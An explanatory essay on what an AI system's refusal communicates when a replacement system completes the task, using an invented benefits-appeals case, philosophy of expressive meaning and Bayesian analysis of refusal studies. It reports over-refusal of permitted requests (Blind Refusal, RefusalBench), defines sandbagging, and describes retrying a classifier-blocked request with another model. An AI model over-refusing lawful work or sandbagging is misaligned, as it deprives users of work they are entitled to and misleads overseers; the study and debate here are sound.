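# What AI refusals communicate when another system does the task anyway

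## Refusing a task that another AI system will complete

A *refusal* occurs when an AI system, such as a chatbot or automated agent, openly declines all or part of a task it is able to do. The *requester* is the person or organisation that asked for the task. Several companies now sell systems of similar ability, so a requester can often take a refused task to a *replacement system*, which completes it. The refusal is *non-blocking* if the result is the same as the first system would have produced. Such a refusal may still matter for what it communicates, and the debate over this draws on ethics, the theory of social norms, and the way companies now train their models.

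Suppose a city office has a backlog of appeals against welfare benefit decisions and asks an AI system to make the final ruling on every appeal. Staff will sign the rulings, but nobody expects them to reopen the files. The system declines to make the final rulings but offers to summarise the evidence and draft a ruling for an official to consider. Within an hour, the office has set up a second system, from another company, which accepts the whole job. The appeals are decided as they would have been if the first system had agreed.

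The case is invented, but it resembles a Nevada plan for unemployment appeals described by The Nevada Independent. Under the plan, an AI tool reviews the material from a hearing, checks the relevant state law and issues a ruling, which a human referee must approve. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, faults that the agency says it has fixed. Associated Press' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) put the total price of the Google-run tool at $2.6 million. Fortune (2024) reported that critics had worried early on that human reviewers would give cases only a cursory look. No AI system refused a task in Nevada, but the work is divided the same way as in the city's request.

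### Why one delegation looks harmless

*Delegation* means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person or institution would otherwise handle. The city's delegation is easy to defend because claimants wait less, a person still signs every ruling, and the city can rehire its appeals officers if the experiment goes badly.

Such delegations become worrying when they add up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements, without machines suddenly seizing power. On its account, large institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people to do their work, and those people can object, delay or make an exception. An appeals officer who finds a rule absurd when she applies it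 to a claimant has some room to act on that judgment, so a government that wants the rule applied harshly needs her cooperation. Once AI does the work, the government no longer needs it. The losses can also reinforce each other, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and they may eventually be impossible to undo. The city's plan to hire its appeals officers back, for example, depends on someone still training people for the job.

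This kind of harm is hard to see one piece at a time. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, retells an example from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one bean from each of a hundred plates. No single bean matters to anybody, yet the villagers lose their lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, not for none of it. The control that people lose when one benefits office is delegated may be similarly small. But a bandit who stays at home leaves some beans on the plates, whereas after a non-blocking refusal another system does the task and people lose the same control. Glover's principle therefore shows why the delegation could be bad, but not that refusing does any good.

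A system that faithfully does what its user wants is no protection either. The benefits office wants its backlog cleared, and the replacement system clears it. The tax office gets what it wants too. Every requester is satisfied, but none of them asked for the combined effect, which is why Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning each system separately is enough. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* makes the related point that people could lose control even if developers build AI systems that never scheme or seek power. A system would have to take some account of people other than its user. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* presents this as an open choice for developers and customers, who could treat AI as a channel for the user's will or as something closer to a citizen whose decisions weigh the interests of wider society. The first system in the benefits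 case leans only mildly towards the citizen, because it steps back from just one role.

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about the future, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this type, despite their differences, all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The benefits case requires only the weaker claim that if enough offices hand over final authority, people will lose some control they would have wanted to keep.

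### The replaceability argument

Suppose the weaker claim is true. The first system's refusal still kept no authority in human hands, because the second system took the job. The *replaceability argument* generalises the complaint:

1. Another system will do the task anyway.
2. The result will be the same.
3. Only results count.
4. So refusing has no point.

The argument is much older than AI. Glover discussed a scientist who justifies taking a job in a chemical weapons laboratory by saying that somebody else would take it otherwise. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied the argument to beneficial work. For example, Sophie works for a charity and saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill reasoned the same way about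 harmful work, arguing that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company adds only the emissions that her replacement would not have caused, which may be none.

When a person refuses a task, the outcome usually changes at least slightly, because no two employees are identical. When an AI system refuses, the change can be smaller. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for programmers, says that when a safety classifier on one of the company's newer models declines a request, the programmer can usually still get an answer by sending it to another Claude model, and it explains how to set up the retry. The classifier is a filter that detects requests in certain policy areas, not a model objecting to the role it has been offered. Replacement also happens between companies. Anthropic would not let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal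 autonomous weapons, and Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* recounts that the department signed a contract with OpenAI for substitute systems. In that dispute the company refused, not the model, and the replacement was slow enough that the US military went on using Claude in the war in Iran.

In the benefits case, we assume that the replacement is complete. The other system issues the same rulings at the same cost, with no delay that matters to any claimant. This assumption deliberately favors the replaceability argument, because it removes every practical benefit the refusal might have had and leaves only what the refusal communicates.

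Even on that assumption, the argument is weak because it uses the word "result" in two senses. In the second premise it means the outcome of the task, which is that the same appeals succeed and fail. In the third premise it has to cover everything that follows from refusing, since someone who thinks only results count has no reason to ignore some of them. The conclusion follows only if the refusal has no effects apart from its effect on the task. MacAskill himself relied on an effect beyond the task. He did not defend becoming a hit man in order to give the money away, partly because it would damage the person's ability to win others over to philanthropy and might discredit the whole idea. That damage would occur even if another hit man would have taken every contract.

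### Expressive meaning, signals and norms

There are three ways for a refusal to communicate something, and each one denies a different part of the argument.

*Expressive meaning* is the attitude an act conveys under a reasonable public interpretation, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. An AI system that refuses to make the final decision on a person's benefits might convey that the decision should be made by someone who can be held accountable for it. Those who think this gives the refusal a point reject the premise that only results matter. They can accept that the refusal changed nothing about the outcome and still hold that it matters what the first system took part in.

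A *signal* is an observable act that should change an observer's beliefs because it is more likely in some circumstances than in others. If a system is more likely to decline final rulings when its developer has trained it to leave them to people, a city auditor who hears of a refusal learns something about the developer. How much she learns depends on those likelihoods. One can accept the premise about results and still deny that the results are the same, because the auditor now believes something she otherwise would not.

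A *norm* is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think that they should. If the refusal helps to establish a norm that officials decide appeals themselves, it affects other offices and later decisions. On this reply, too, refusing and complying have different results. The premise that another system will do the task anyway may be true of today's request but false of one next year, if fewer offices ask and fewer systems accept by then.

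The three differ in whether the value of refusing would survive if nobody observed the refusal, and in whether it depends on what observers expect of each other. A refusal may go unobserved if a programmer automates the retry, so that the first system declines and the second accepts without anyone reading the refusal.

| | Part of the argument it denies | Survives if nobody observes the refusal? | Depends on what observers expect of each other? |
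|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive meaning | Only results count | Yes | No |
| Signal | The result will be the same | No | No, one observer is enough |
| Norm | The result will be the same and, for later requests, another system will do the task anyway | No | Yes |

The "yes" for expressive meaning is the most disputable entry, since some people will doubt that a message without a reader is worth anything. A sceptic can more easily accept the entries for signals and norms. Glover believed that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but he warned that acts that appear to make no difference often have hidden side effects. Some of these spiral, as when a losing party sheds voters because it is losing. He also thought that if people generally believed they may do bad things whenever it makes no difference, they would rationalise a lot of bad behaviour, so even someone who accepts the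 principle may have reason to keep it quiet. An AI system that told its users "another system would do this anyway" would be publicising that principle.

### The two expectations behind a norm

Norms need a closer definition, because it is easy to confuse them with habits or with personal convictions. The standard account comes from Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, and its opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, states the conditions formally. A rule R for a type of situation S is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows the rule and prefers to follow it on condition that two beliefs hold:

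- *Empirical expectation*: enough other people follow R in situations of type S.
- *Normative expectation*: enough other people think that one ought to follow R in those situations. Some people also need to believe that the others may punish a breach or reward compliance.

In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso class empirical expectations as first-order beliefs, about what people do, and normative expectations as second-order beliefs, about what people believe one ought to do. A person follows a norm on the condition that they hold these expectations, and stops when they no longer hold them. Someone who would keep to the rule regardless of what others did or thought has a moral conviction.

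Suppose the rule is that a human makes the final ruling on a benefit appeal, and the population is the managers of benefits offices. Each manager saves money by delegating the ruling to an AI system, though all of them might prefer that none did. Bicchieri calls situations that combine a conflict of interest with a possible joint gain mixed-motive games, and she thinks social norms are needed in them. A manager may keep her appeals officers as long as she believes that other cities keep theirs and that her peers would think badly of her if she did not. Managers will differ in how many other cities they need to see doing so. Bicchieri's account also allows a norm to exist while nobody follows it. Many managers might be willing to comply, but each might delegate because she supposes that the rest already have.

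Prohibitions are also hard to observe, because the forbidden act mostly does not occur and an outsider cannot tell from its absence whether a rule is at work. For example, nobody notices the appeals that a city did not hand to a machine. A refusal at least states the rule to a person who was about to break it. But in the running case, the office saw one system decline and another accept without comment on the same day, and the acceptance is also evidence about what is normal. If the refusal changes either expectation, it has to do so despite that evidence.

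Public expectations of AI may be easier to change now than they will be later. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that the public does not yet have firm expectations about how AI should behave, and could come to expect ethical commitments from AI systems or to see them as pure instruments. The essay also notes that modest effects can become enormous over hundreds of millions of interactions, so the small benefits of individual refusals can also add up, unless competition erases the differences between systems first.

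### The stance developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should refuse. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the central passage, which says Claude should be open about not helping, "taking the stance of a transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". If Claude helps only in part, it should make clear where it is holding back. The passage rules out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the best the system can do. The first system in the benefits case met this standard when it said which part of the job it would not do and offered to do the rest properly.

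An objector of this sort withholds its own work without trying to stop the task. It does not sabotage anyone else's work, and it leaves the requester free to go elsewhere, so another system completing the task is an ordinary outcome and does not mean the stance failed. The stance is also safer to permit when the objector can be replaced. If one system did all of a city's administrative work and nothing could take its place, its refusals could close the city down. Observers can interpret a refusal only if it is open, because a ruling made bad in secret looks like incompetence. A refusal will also tell people less if Claude keeps its reasons to itself, which the constitution allows where that seems prudent.

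Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, finds the treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of Anthropic's constitution. He quotes its comparison with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, which the constitution applies even to requests from Anthropic. He also notes that the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models but not some specialised ones, that the company has said models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it, and that a private firm wrote it without democratic authority. A benefits office with a backlog is also a very different case from a soldier facing protesters. The city's request is lawful and ordinary, and some readers will see the first system's answer as an *over-refusal*, the refusal of an acceptable request.

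Whether the refusal has any effect depends on who hears about it. The closest audience is the users, both the staff who made the request and other offices considering the same one. Regulators and courts may learn of it later, for instance if a claimant challenges a ruling and her lawyer discovers that one system declined to make it. Rival developers, including the maker of the replacement system, can copy the limit or advertise that their systems don't have it. If someone writes about the refusal, the account may also end up in the training data of later AI models.

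## What a refusal expresses apart from its results

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research. The colleague answers that the research will continue without him, and that if he declines, the job will go to a man who has no scruples about it and will push the research along faster. By taking the job, George could support his family and slow the research.

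Williams meant the case as an attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. A utilitarian has to say that George should accept the job, and Williams disagreed. He also objected that utilitarians reach this answer too easily, because they hold George as responsible for the other chemist's work as for his own and count George's convictions as one more preference to add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* presents much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and projects.

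George's refusal would make things slightly worse, whereas a non-blocking refusal leaves the result of the task as it was. If George has a reason to refuse, an AI system or its developer might have a similar reason at a lower price. Williams located George's reason in his integrity. Expressive theorists look instead at the attitude an act conveys towards other people, and their argument can run as follows:

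1. Acts have public meanings.
2. Some of those meanings give reasons for action that do not depend on results.
3. Taking part in a wrong conveys acceptance of it.
4. So an agent may have a reason to refuse to take part, even when someone else will do the same work.

The conclusion leaves open how strong the reason is, and other reasons may outweigh it.

### Public meaning

In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argue that an act expresses a state of mind when it manifests that state, whether or not the agent wants anyone to notice. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with stealing a purse, though she hopes nobody sees them. Communication also requires the agent to intend that others recognise both her state of mind and this intention.

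Agents can be wrong about what their acts express. In one of the article's examples, a white man checking into a hotel hands his car keys to the first black man he sees, who is wearing a business suit and is not a valet. He means no offence, but he has insulted the other man. Common opinion can be wrong too. Many Americans thought it respectful for men to compliment female colleagues on their looks, until feminists pointed out that the habit treated women as decoration and not as serious workers. Anderson and Pildes conclude that a community must be able to recognise an act's meaning in light of its practices and history, but need not have recognised it yet.

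In *Expressive theories of law*, Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, asked whether a law has meaning in the way a sentence does or only in the way that dark clouds "mean" rain, and he concluded that expressive theories were not persuasive. Anderson and Pildes took him to mean that an official act has expressive meaning only if somebody intends to communicate something by it, and they replied that he had confused expression with communication. Suppose a judge tells a vicious criminal that the state condemns his crime, and then lets him go. The public would rightly think that the judge did not mean it, so punishment must express something that the words alone do not. In a rejoinder, Adler agreed that the two sides had been arguing about different things. He had confined his critique to linguistic meaning and took no position on theories about anything else.

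Adler's critique therefore does not refute the first step, but the reply to it makes the theory harder to apply to chatbots. A refusal usually arrives as a few sentences, and Anderson and Pildes would treat those sentences as only part of the evidence for what it means. Like the judge who condemns the criminal and sends him home, a system that says people should decide benefit appeals and then issues the rulings contradicts its words by its conduct.

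### Reasons that do not depend on results

Someone who thinks only results matter can accept that acts have meanings and still care only about the effects of those meanings. Adler points out that a utilitarian will agree that an official ought to say something if saying it satisfies the most preferences, and that this does not make the utilitarian an expressivist. He also describes how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein backed away from the idea that messages matter in themselves. Some people object that emissions trading treats nature as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein did not think this was a good objection if trading could save billions of dollars for the same environmental protection.

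Anderson and Pildes answer with cases that have the same results but differ morally. One man doesn't visit his mother in hospital because he has a contagious illness, and another doesn't visit because he would find it unpleasant. Only the second is callous. In another example, neighbours toss beer bottles onto someone's lawn. If the wind had blown the bottles there from the neighbours' bin, the owner would have had the same mess to clear up but no rudeness to resent. Anderson and Pildes call the rudeness an *expressive harm*, which a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express the wrong attitude towards her.

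If letting a machine make the final decision on someone's benefits is disrespectful, an AI system can have a reason to refuse even when its replacement will treat the claimant with the same disrespect. This follows from Anderson and Pildes's view because they do not regard proper expression as a quantity to maximise. They compare expressive principles to rules of grammar, which constrain what a speaker says but don't require her to increase the number of correct sentences in the world. She isn't entitled to use bad grammar just because the next person will. Consequences still matter on this view, since ignoring what happens to people is itself a way of failing to care about them.

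Robert Nozick tried to fit such reasons into decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Nozick, in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, a lecture that he developed into *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), observed that standard theory passes value back to an act from the outcomes it may cause. He thought value could also flow back from whatever the act stands for, and he called this *symbolic utility*. In the book, Nozick proposed that a rational person maximises a weighted sum:

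decision-value = (w₁ × causal utility) + (w₂ × evidential utility) + (w₃ × symbolic utility)

Causal utility is the expected value of what the act brings about. Evidential utility is the expected value of how things would stand given the news that the agent had done it. If refusing and complying tie on both, symbolic utility decides, however small its weight. When they do not tie, the weights matter a great deal, but the formula gives little guidance on how much a symbolic reason should count. Nozick acknowledged in the lecture that a detailed theory of symbolic utility was still to come.

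Nozick also worried that symbolic acts can do harm. He suggested that some people keep supporting certain drug laws because the laws symbolise reducing drug use, whatever the evidence about their effects. He advised looking for another act that symbolises the goal almost as well without the bad consequences. By that test, a refusal would be suspect if it left benefit claimants waiting longer, and less so if it left their wait unchanged.

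### Taking part and accepting

The third step, that taking part in a wrong conveys acceptance of it, is the weakest as it stands. People take part in things for many reasons. Liberman's *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!* opens with a quotation from a writer who rejects the idea that a vote expresses all of the voter's moral convictions. Similarly, a chemist who takes the weapons job for the salary might say that he still deplores the weapons.

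In an essay first published in 1979, the philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a worker in a car factory that has just switched to making tanks for an unjust war. The factory can easily replace him if he resigns, and will fire him if he protests. He belongs to an unpopular race and believes nobody would listen to him anyway. Hill thought the worker seems complicit in the war if he quietly goes on building tanks. Hill used "complicity" narrowly, to mean making a direct and substantial contribution to a wrong, freely and knowingly, with acceptable alternatives available. "Someone else would have" and "I only wanted the money" are generally not excuses.

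Hill's definition doesn't mention acceptance, and the argument works better without it. A person who knowingly builds the tanks may hate the war, but his conduct shows that he doesn't treat its injustice as a sufficient reason to stop. This claim is weaker than saying he accepts the war, but it is enough to give him a reason to leave. It also fits Anderson and Pildes's account, in which an act expresses an attitude through which considerations the agent counts as reasons.

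How much an agent contributes may depend on what others do with the work. In Hill's example, a butler sells detailed drawings of his employer's estate, which may be harmless if the buyer is an art dealer but not if he is a notorious burglar. The first system in the benefits case offered to draft rulings and leave the decisions to officials. If the officials sign every draft unread, drafting contributes about as much as ruling would have, and leaving the decisions to them expresses much less than it appears to.

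The tank worker could avoid complicity by resigning without giving reasons, so a reason to stay out of a task is not by itself a reason to refuse it openly. Hill considered two explanations of why protest might still be admirable and found both inadequate. Protest may relieve the protester's feelings, but that is not a moral achievement. It may also punish the wrongdoers, but the worst of them are the least likely to care. He preferred the idea that protest lets a person *disassociate* himself from a wrong, because who someone is morally depends partly on whom he associates with and what symbolic gestures he is willing to make.

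### Clean hands

Many people find this self-absorbed. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991) opens with their suspicion that futile protest comes from a self-righteous wish "to be, or appear, morally 'pure'". The complaint has obvious force in George's case, since his wife and children would suffer for his scruples.

In a later essay, Williams thought the charge of self-indulgence was fair against only some refusals. George is self-indulgent if he declines because he likes to think of himself as a man of principle, but not if he declines because of what the weapons would do to people, since his attention is then on them. Anderson and Pildes similarly observe that a benevolent person aims at other people's good, not at being benevolent. This reply clears the sincere objector of the charge, although it may be hard for anyone, including the objector, to tell which motive led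 to the refusal.

Another objection applies even to sincere objectors. Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, discusses Americans who declared that Donald Trump was not their president. She supports their resistance and assumes for the sake of argument that they did separate themselves from the injustice they opposed. She argues that this separation helps in deciding whom to blame but does little to change society, because it draws attention to good and bad individuals and away from the system that produces the injustice. The objection also applies to gradual disempowerment, where people can lose control even if every office acts reasonably. An expressive theorist can concede this, because the expressive argument gives one agent a reason to stay out of one task and shouldn't be presented as a remedy for the larger problem.

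### Who speaks when an AI system refuses

George can say what he thinks of chemical weapons, but it is less clear whose attitude an AI system's refusal would express. It could be the developer's, nobody's, or the model's, though whether models have attitudes is an open question.

In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a think-tank report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when she repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries without a warning. Copilot gave its reason when she pressed it, but she was not satisfied. She instead attributed the refusal to the developer's concern about its reputation and legal liability, and thought it looked more like censorship than protection. This is one person's interpretation of one system, so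 it cannot establish what refusals generally mean to the public, but it suggests that explaining a refusal may not satisfy a user.

Anderson and Pildes argue that a group, such as a company, has a belief or attitude if and only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. For example, residents who all dislike one neighbour might agree that their block association will ignore personal dislikes. The association can then be friendly to him even though none of its members are. A developer could likewise commit itself to leaving final benefit rulings to people, whatever its individual engineers think. Three test cases help to distinguish this possibility from the other two.

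Suppose a programmer has automated the retry, so nobody at the benefits office learns that the first system declined. If the model has an attitude, its refusal still expresses it, just as the shoplifter's glances express her intention in an empty shop. But the model has probably not disassociated itself from the task, since Zheng reports that theorists think this requires both an inner attitude of condemnation and an act that others can discern. If the attitude belongs to the developer, the refusal carries out the developer's policy whether or not anyone reads it. But if the retry goes to another model from the same company, as Anthropic's fallback allows, the company as a whole has supplied the work, and it is hard to argue that the company stayed out of it.

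A faulty filter might block one request in a hundred, whatever the subject, and print the same paragraph about human accountability each time. An official who receives the paragraph may take it for a principled objection to machine rulings. She would be mistaken, as the owner of the lawn would be if he took offence at bottles the wind had blown there, because the filter could just as easily have blocked a request for a soup recipe with the same words. At most, its refusal expresses the developer's carelessness towards users. By contrast, the first system in the benefits case refused to make the final rulings but offered to draft them, which makes sense only if something distinguished the two tasks.

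**A refusal that the developer disowns.** A developer may announce that a refusal was a mistake and retrain the model. If the model has attitudes, the refusal may have been its own, like the objection of an employee whose firm later contradicts her. If it has none, whether the refusal expressed the developer's attitude depends largely on how the model came to refuse. Anderson and Pildes note that courts do not simply accept a legislature's stated purpose, because it may be a pretext. Similarly, a company that deliberately trained its model to be a conscientious objector, then disowned an objection that lost it a customer, could not easily claim that the refusal had nothing to do with the company. That claim would be more plausible if the model had learned to refuse by accident. In either case, the retraining also expresses something, and does so more convincingly than the announcement.

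The developer is therefore the most plausible speaker in ordinary cases, but only if it chose the policy behind the refusal and stands by it.

### If the model has no attitudes

Parts of the argument fail if models have no attitudes. A system without convictions has no integrity to protect, so it cannot have George's reason. It also cannot disassociate itself from anything, because Hill, as Zheng notes, required real disapproval behind the gesture. Such a system also has nothing to give up, and some of the philosophers Zheng discusses think that disassociation is stronger the more a person gives up for it. One of them holds that employees must risk their jobs to escape blame for their employer's injustice.

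A developer that thinks it wrong to let a machine make final rulings on people's benefits has a reason not to supply the machine, even if another supplier will. The developer also decides about a whole class of requests at once. Nozick thought that when people adopt a principle, each act under it comes to stand for all the others, so one biscuit can stand for a lifetime of snacking. Each refused benefits job can stand for the developer's whole policy in the same way. Hill's conditions weaken this reason, however. As Zheng explains, Hill counted symbolic protest as disassociation only when no genuine opposition was possible, and a large AI company can usually do more than have its chatbot decline, such as lobbying for a law or writing the limit into its contracts.

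A refusal might convey respect for claimants even if neither the model nor anyone at the company feels any. Anderson and Pildes observe that musicians can play sad music without feeling sad, and that lawmakers who feel no contempt for black people can still pass a law that expresses it. This kind of expression is a reasonable account of what a refusal means, but an attitude that nobody holds doesn't give anyone a reason to act. The person or company deciding whether the system will refuse needs a reason that they can hold themselves.

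### What this supports in the benefits case

The developer of the first system could defend its policy by saying that the city owes each claimant a decision from someone accountable for it, and that the company will not supply a substitute. This reason is coherent and holds even though the second system issued the same rulings, but it depends entirely on a contested view of what the city owes people. A claimant who has waited months for her money may feel that a prompt ruling from a machine shows her more respect than a late one from an official. Anderson and Pildes would agree that showing concern for people largely means pursuing what is good for them.

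What a refusal expresses is enough to make it permissible, and even sensible, when it leaves claimants no worse off, especially if the refusing system does the rest of the work properly. This doesn't show that every developer must adopt the same policy, and it doesn't entitle the first developer to claim that it protected anyone. If no other system took over and the appeals went undecided, the same reason would have to be weighed against the claimants' need for their benefits. It would probably not justify refusing a lawful request when an official signs every ruling.

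## When a refusal gives an observer information

An outsider may want to use a refusal as evidence, whatever it expresses. Suppose a city auditor has a list of several hundred tasks that city offices have given to AI systems, but has time to examine only a few. Some of these delegations are *improper*, meaning she would object to them if she knew all the facts. She hears that one AI system declined a task before another took it on, and has to decide whether to examine that task first.

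Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after the refusal = odds before × (chance of refusing an improper request ÷ chance of refusing a proper one)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose 20% of delegations of this kind are improper, odds of 1 to 4, and the system refuses 60% of the improper ones and 5% of the proper ones. The likelihood ratio is then 12, so a refusal raises the odds of impropriety to 3 to 1 and the probability from 20% to 75%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 delegations, the system refuses 120 of the 200 improper ones and 40 of the 800 proper ones, so 120 of the 160 refusals, or 75%, are of improper delegations.

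Now suppose it refuses 40% of the proper delegations. It still refuses the same 120 improper ones, but also 320 proper ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and a refusal raises the probability of impropriety only to 27%. Over-refusal angers people whose requests were acceptable and also makes justified refusals less useful as evidence.

An auditor who has studied the benefits contract and made up her mind about machine rulings learns little from the refusal. The refusal is most useful to someone who knows only what kind of task it was.

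### What the replacement's acceptance adds

The auditor also knows that the replacement system accepted. If that system accepts 90% of improper requests and 98% of proper ones, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is about 0.92, and the probability of impropriety falls from 75% to about 73%. A more selective replacement, which accepts 40% of improper requests and 95% of proper ones, would lower it to about 56%. Acceptance by an undiscriminating system offsets little of the evidence from the refusal, because that system would probably have accepted either way. A requester who points out that another company's system accepted his request therefore provides little evidence that it was proper, unless he also shows that the system sometimes refuses.

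These figures assume that the two systems judge independently, meaning that once the auditor knows whether a request is proper, learning what one system did does not help her predict what the other did. But developers train their systems on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the systems are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that for almost all pairs of models, when both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that this agreement is stronger among more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong.

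Shared training can push the auditor's estimate in either direction. In the example, the first system refused 120 improper requests and 40 proper ones. An independent, selective replacement would accept 48 of the improper requests and 38 of the proper ones, which makes the probability of impropriety 56%. If the two systems tend to recognise the same improper requests, the replacement might accept only 20 of the 120, and the probability falls to 34%. But if they share false alarms, the replacement might accept only 10 of the 40 proper requests, and then its acceptance *raises* the probability to 83%. The auditor can't tell these situations apart from each system's overall refusal rate alone.

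One large test found overlap in the improper requests that different AI systems refuse. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) pairs requests that would breach Russian codes of professional ethics, such as drafting a client statement that lumps together fees the code requires to be itemised, with legitimate requests in the same setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 improper requests and only 7 of their legitimate counterparts, a likelihood ratio of about 27. An observer who thought a request 20% likely to be improper should therefore raise that to 87% after seeing Sonnet refuse it. The eleven lowest-scoring of the fourteen configurations refused improper requests 274 times in total, and in 251 of those cases (92%) Sonnet had refused the same request. Anichkov and colleagues would expect 66% if the refusals were unrelated.

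Those eleven still refused only about one in eight of the improper requests that Sonnet refused, so an acceptance from one of them is little reassurance that a request is proper. Across all fourteen configurations, 551 answers to improper requests carried a warning without a refusal, and 400 of those supplied the text that broke the code. If the replacement system in the benefits case had added a warning to its rulings, the auditor should not treat its acceptance as clear evidence that the request was proper.

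### The Blind Refusal study

Sonnet's task was fairly easy in one respect, because the legitimate twins asked for nothing wrong. Systems do much worse when the proper requests also look like misconduct. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were just and properly applied. The study calls the others *defeated*, meaning that something about the rule, the authority behind it or the user's situation gave the user good reason not to comply. In one case, a landlord makes tenants report suspicious activity through an app and tells one of them to watch a Somali family. The tenant asks how to make the app send fake "all clear" reports. A small GPT-5.4 model declined and offered lawful ways to handle the landlord.

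Gemini 3 Pro generated the 1,290 requests. Automated checks removed cases if a reasonable person could defend the supposedly unjust rule, or if the method, such as forgery, gave a system a separate reason to refuse. The researchers put the requests to 18 configurations from seven model families and collected more than 23,000 responses. GPT-5.4, which wasn't shown the responding model's name, judged whether a user could do what they had asked about after reading each response. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these verdicts and agreed closely with them.

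The models refused 95.8% of requests to evade just rules and 75.4% of requests to evade defeated rules. The examples below come from the study's definitions and instructions. The rates for unjust content and unfair application are averages over the 18 configurations.

| Type of rule | Example | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Just and properly applied | Limits on how many people a building may hold | 95.8% |
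| Imposed by an illegitimate authority | A military junta's curfew | 67.1% |
| Unjust or absurd in content | A workplace ban on wearing red | about 76% |
| Unfairly applied | A tax on income earned before the tax existed | about 76% |
| Sound, but with a justified exception | A speed limit, when a child needs emergency care | 77.3% |

If requests to evade just rules count as improper and the rest as proper, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is only about 1.3. A refusal would raise an observer's estimate that a request is improper from 20% to 24%. Help was much better evidence than refusal, because the models helped with 4.2% of the improper requests and 24.6% of the proper ones. Seeing a model help could lower the same estimate from 20% to about 4%.

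Some of these refusals had another explanation, because more than half of the requests about defeated rules called for knowledge that others could use to cause harm, such as how to get past an alarm. Excluding those requests, the models still refused 59.6% of requests to evade defeated rules, compared with 92.9% of requests to evade just rules. A refusal would then raise the observer's estimate of the probability that the rule is just from 20% to 28%, which is still a small increase.

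Refusal rates varied widely between models. The most restrictive, a small GPT-5.4 configuration, refused 99.5% of requests to evade just rules and 92.3% of the others, so its refusals gave an observer almost no information. Grok-4 was the most permissive and helped with a third of the requests to evade just rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more willing to help than other models but no better at telling good rules from bad. The differences between models matter most when the system is the one that does the task after another refuses. A refusal from either Grok-4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise a 20% suspicion to 28%. Help from Gemini would lower it to about 2%, but help from Grok only to 13%.

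Observers can learn more from what a refusal contains. In about 43% of the responses about defeated rules, the model declined but considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. It did so in at most 4.5% of the responses about just rules. A refusal that includes this reasoning should therefore lower an observer's suspicion that the rule is just from 20% to under 3%, whereas a log entry recording only that the system refused would raise it. The exact figure is uncertain because GPT-5.4 credited models with more of this reasoning than the human reviewers did.

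There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the study to the benefits case. It counted long, sympathetic answers as refusals if they never gave the requested help, even though many did not openly decline. Its requests were synthetic and its injustices obvious. Most importantly, the city made a lawful request rather than asking for help in breaking a rule. That request closely resembles other lawful ones, such as a request to summarise evidence, and neither *Blind Refusal* nor *TenetBench* measured how well systems tell proper delegations of that kind from improper ones.

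### Other sources of noise

In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of a set of prompts about biological research, including 92% of the benign ones, so its refusals gave an observer almost no information about whether a particular prompt was dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81% of the whole set and 42% of the benign prompts, so its refusals were somewhat more informative. Amazon Nova Pro refused under 1% of prompts in the standard framing and 87% in another. An observer who knew its refusal rate in only one of these framings would badly misjudge its refusals in the other.

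Settings can matter as well as wording. Anichkov and colleagues found that switching on step-by-step reasoning halved the refusals of two Qwen models, though the models still warned about many of the requests they now carried out. The same system may therefore give different evidence in a chatbot than in an office's back-end software.

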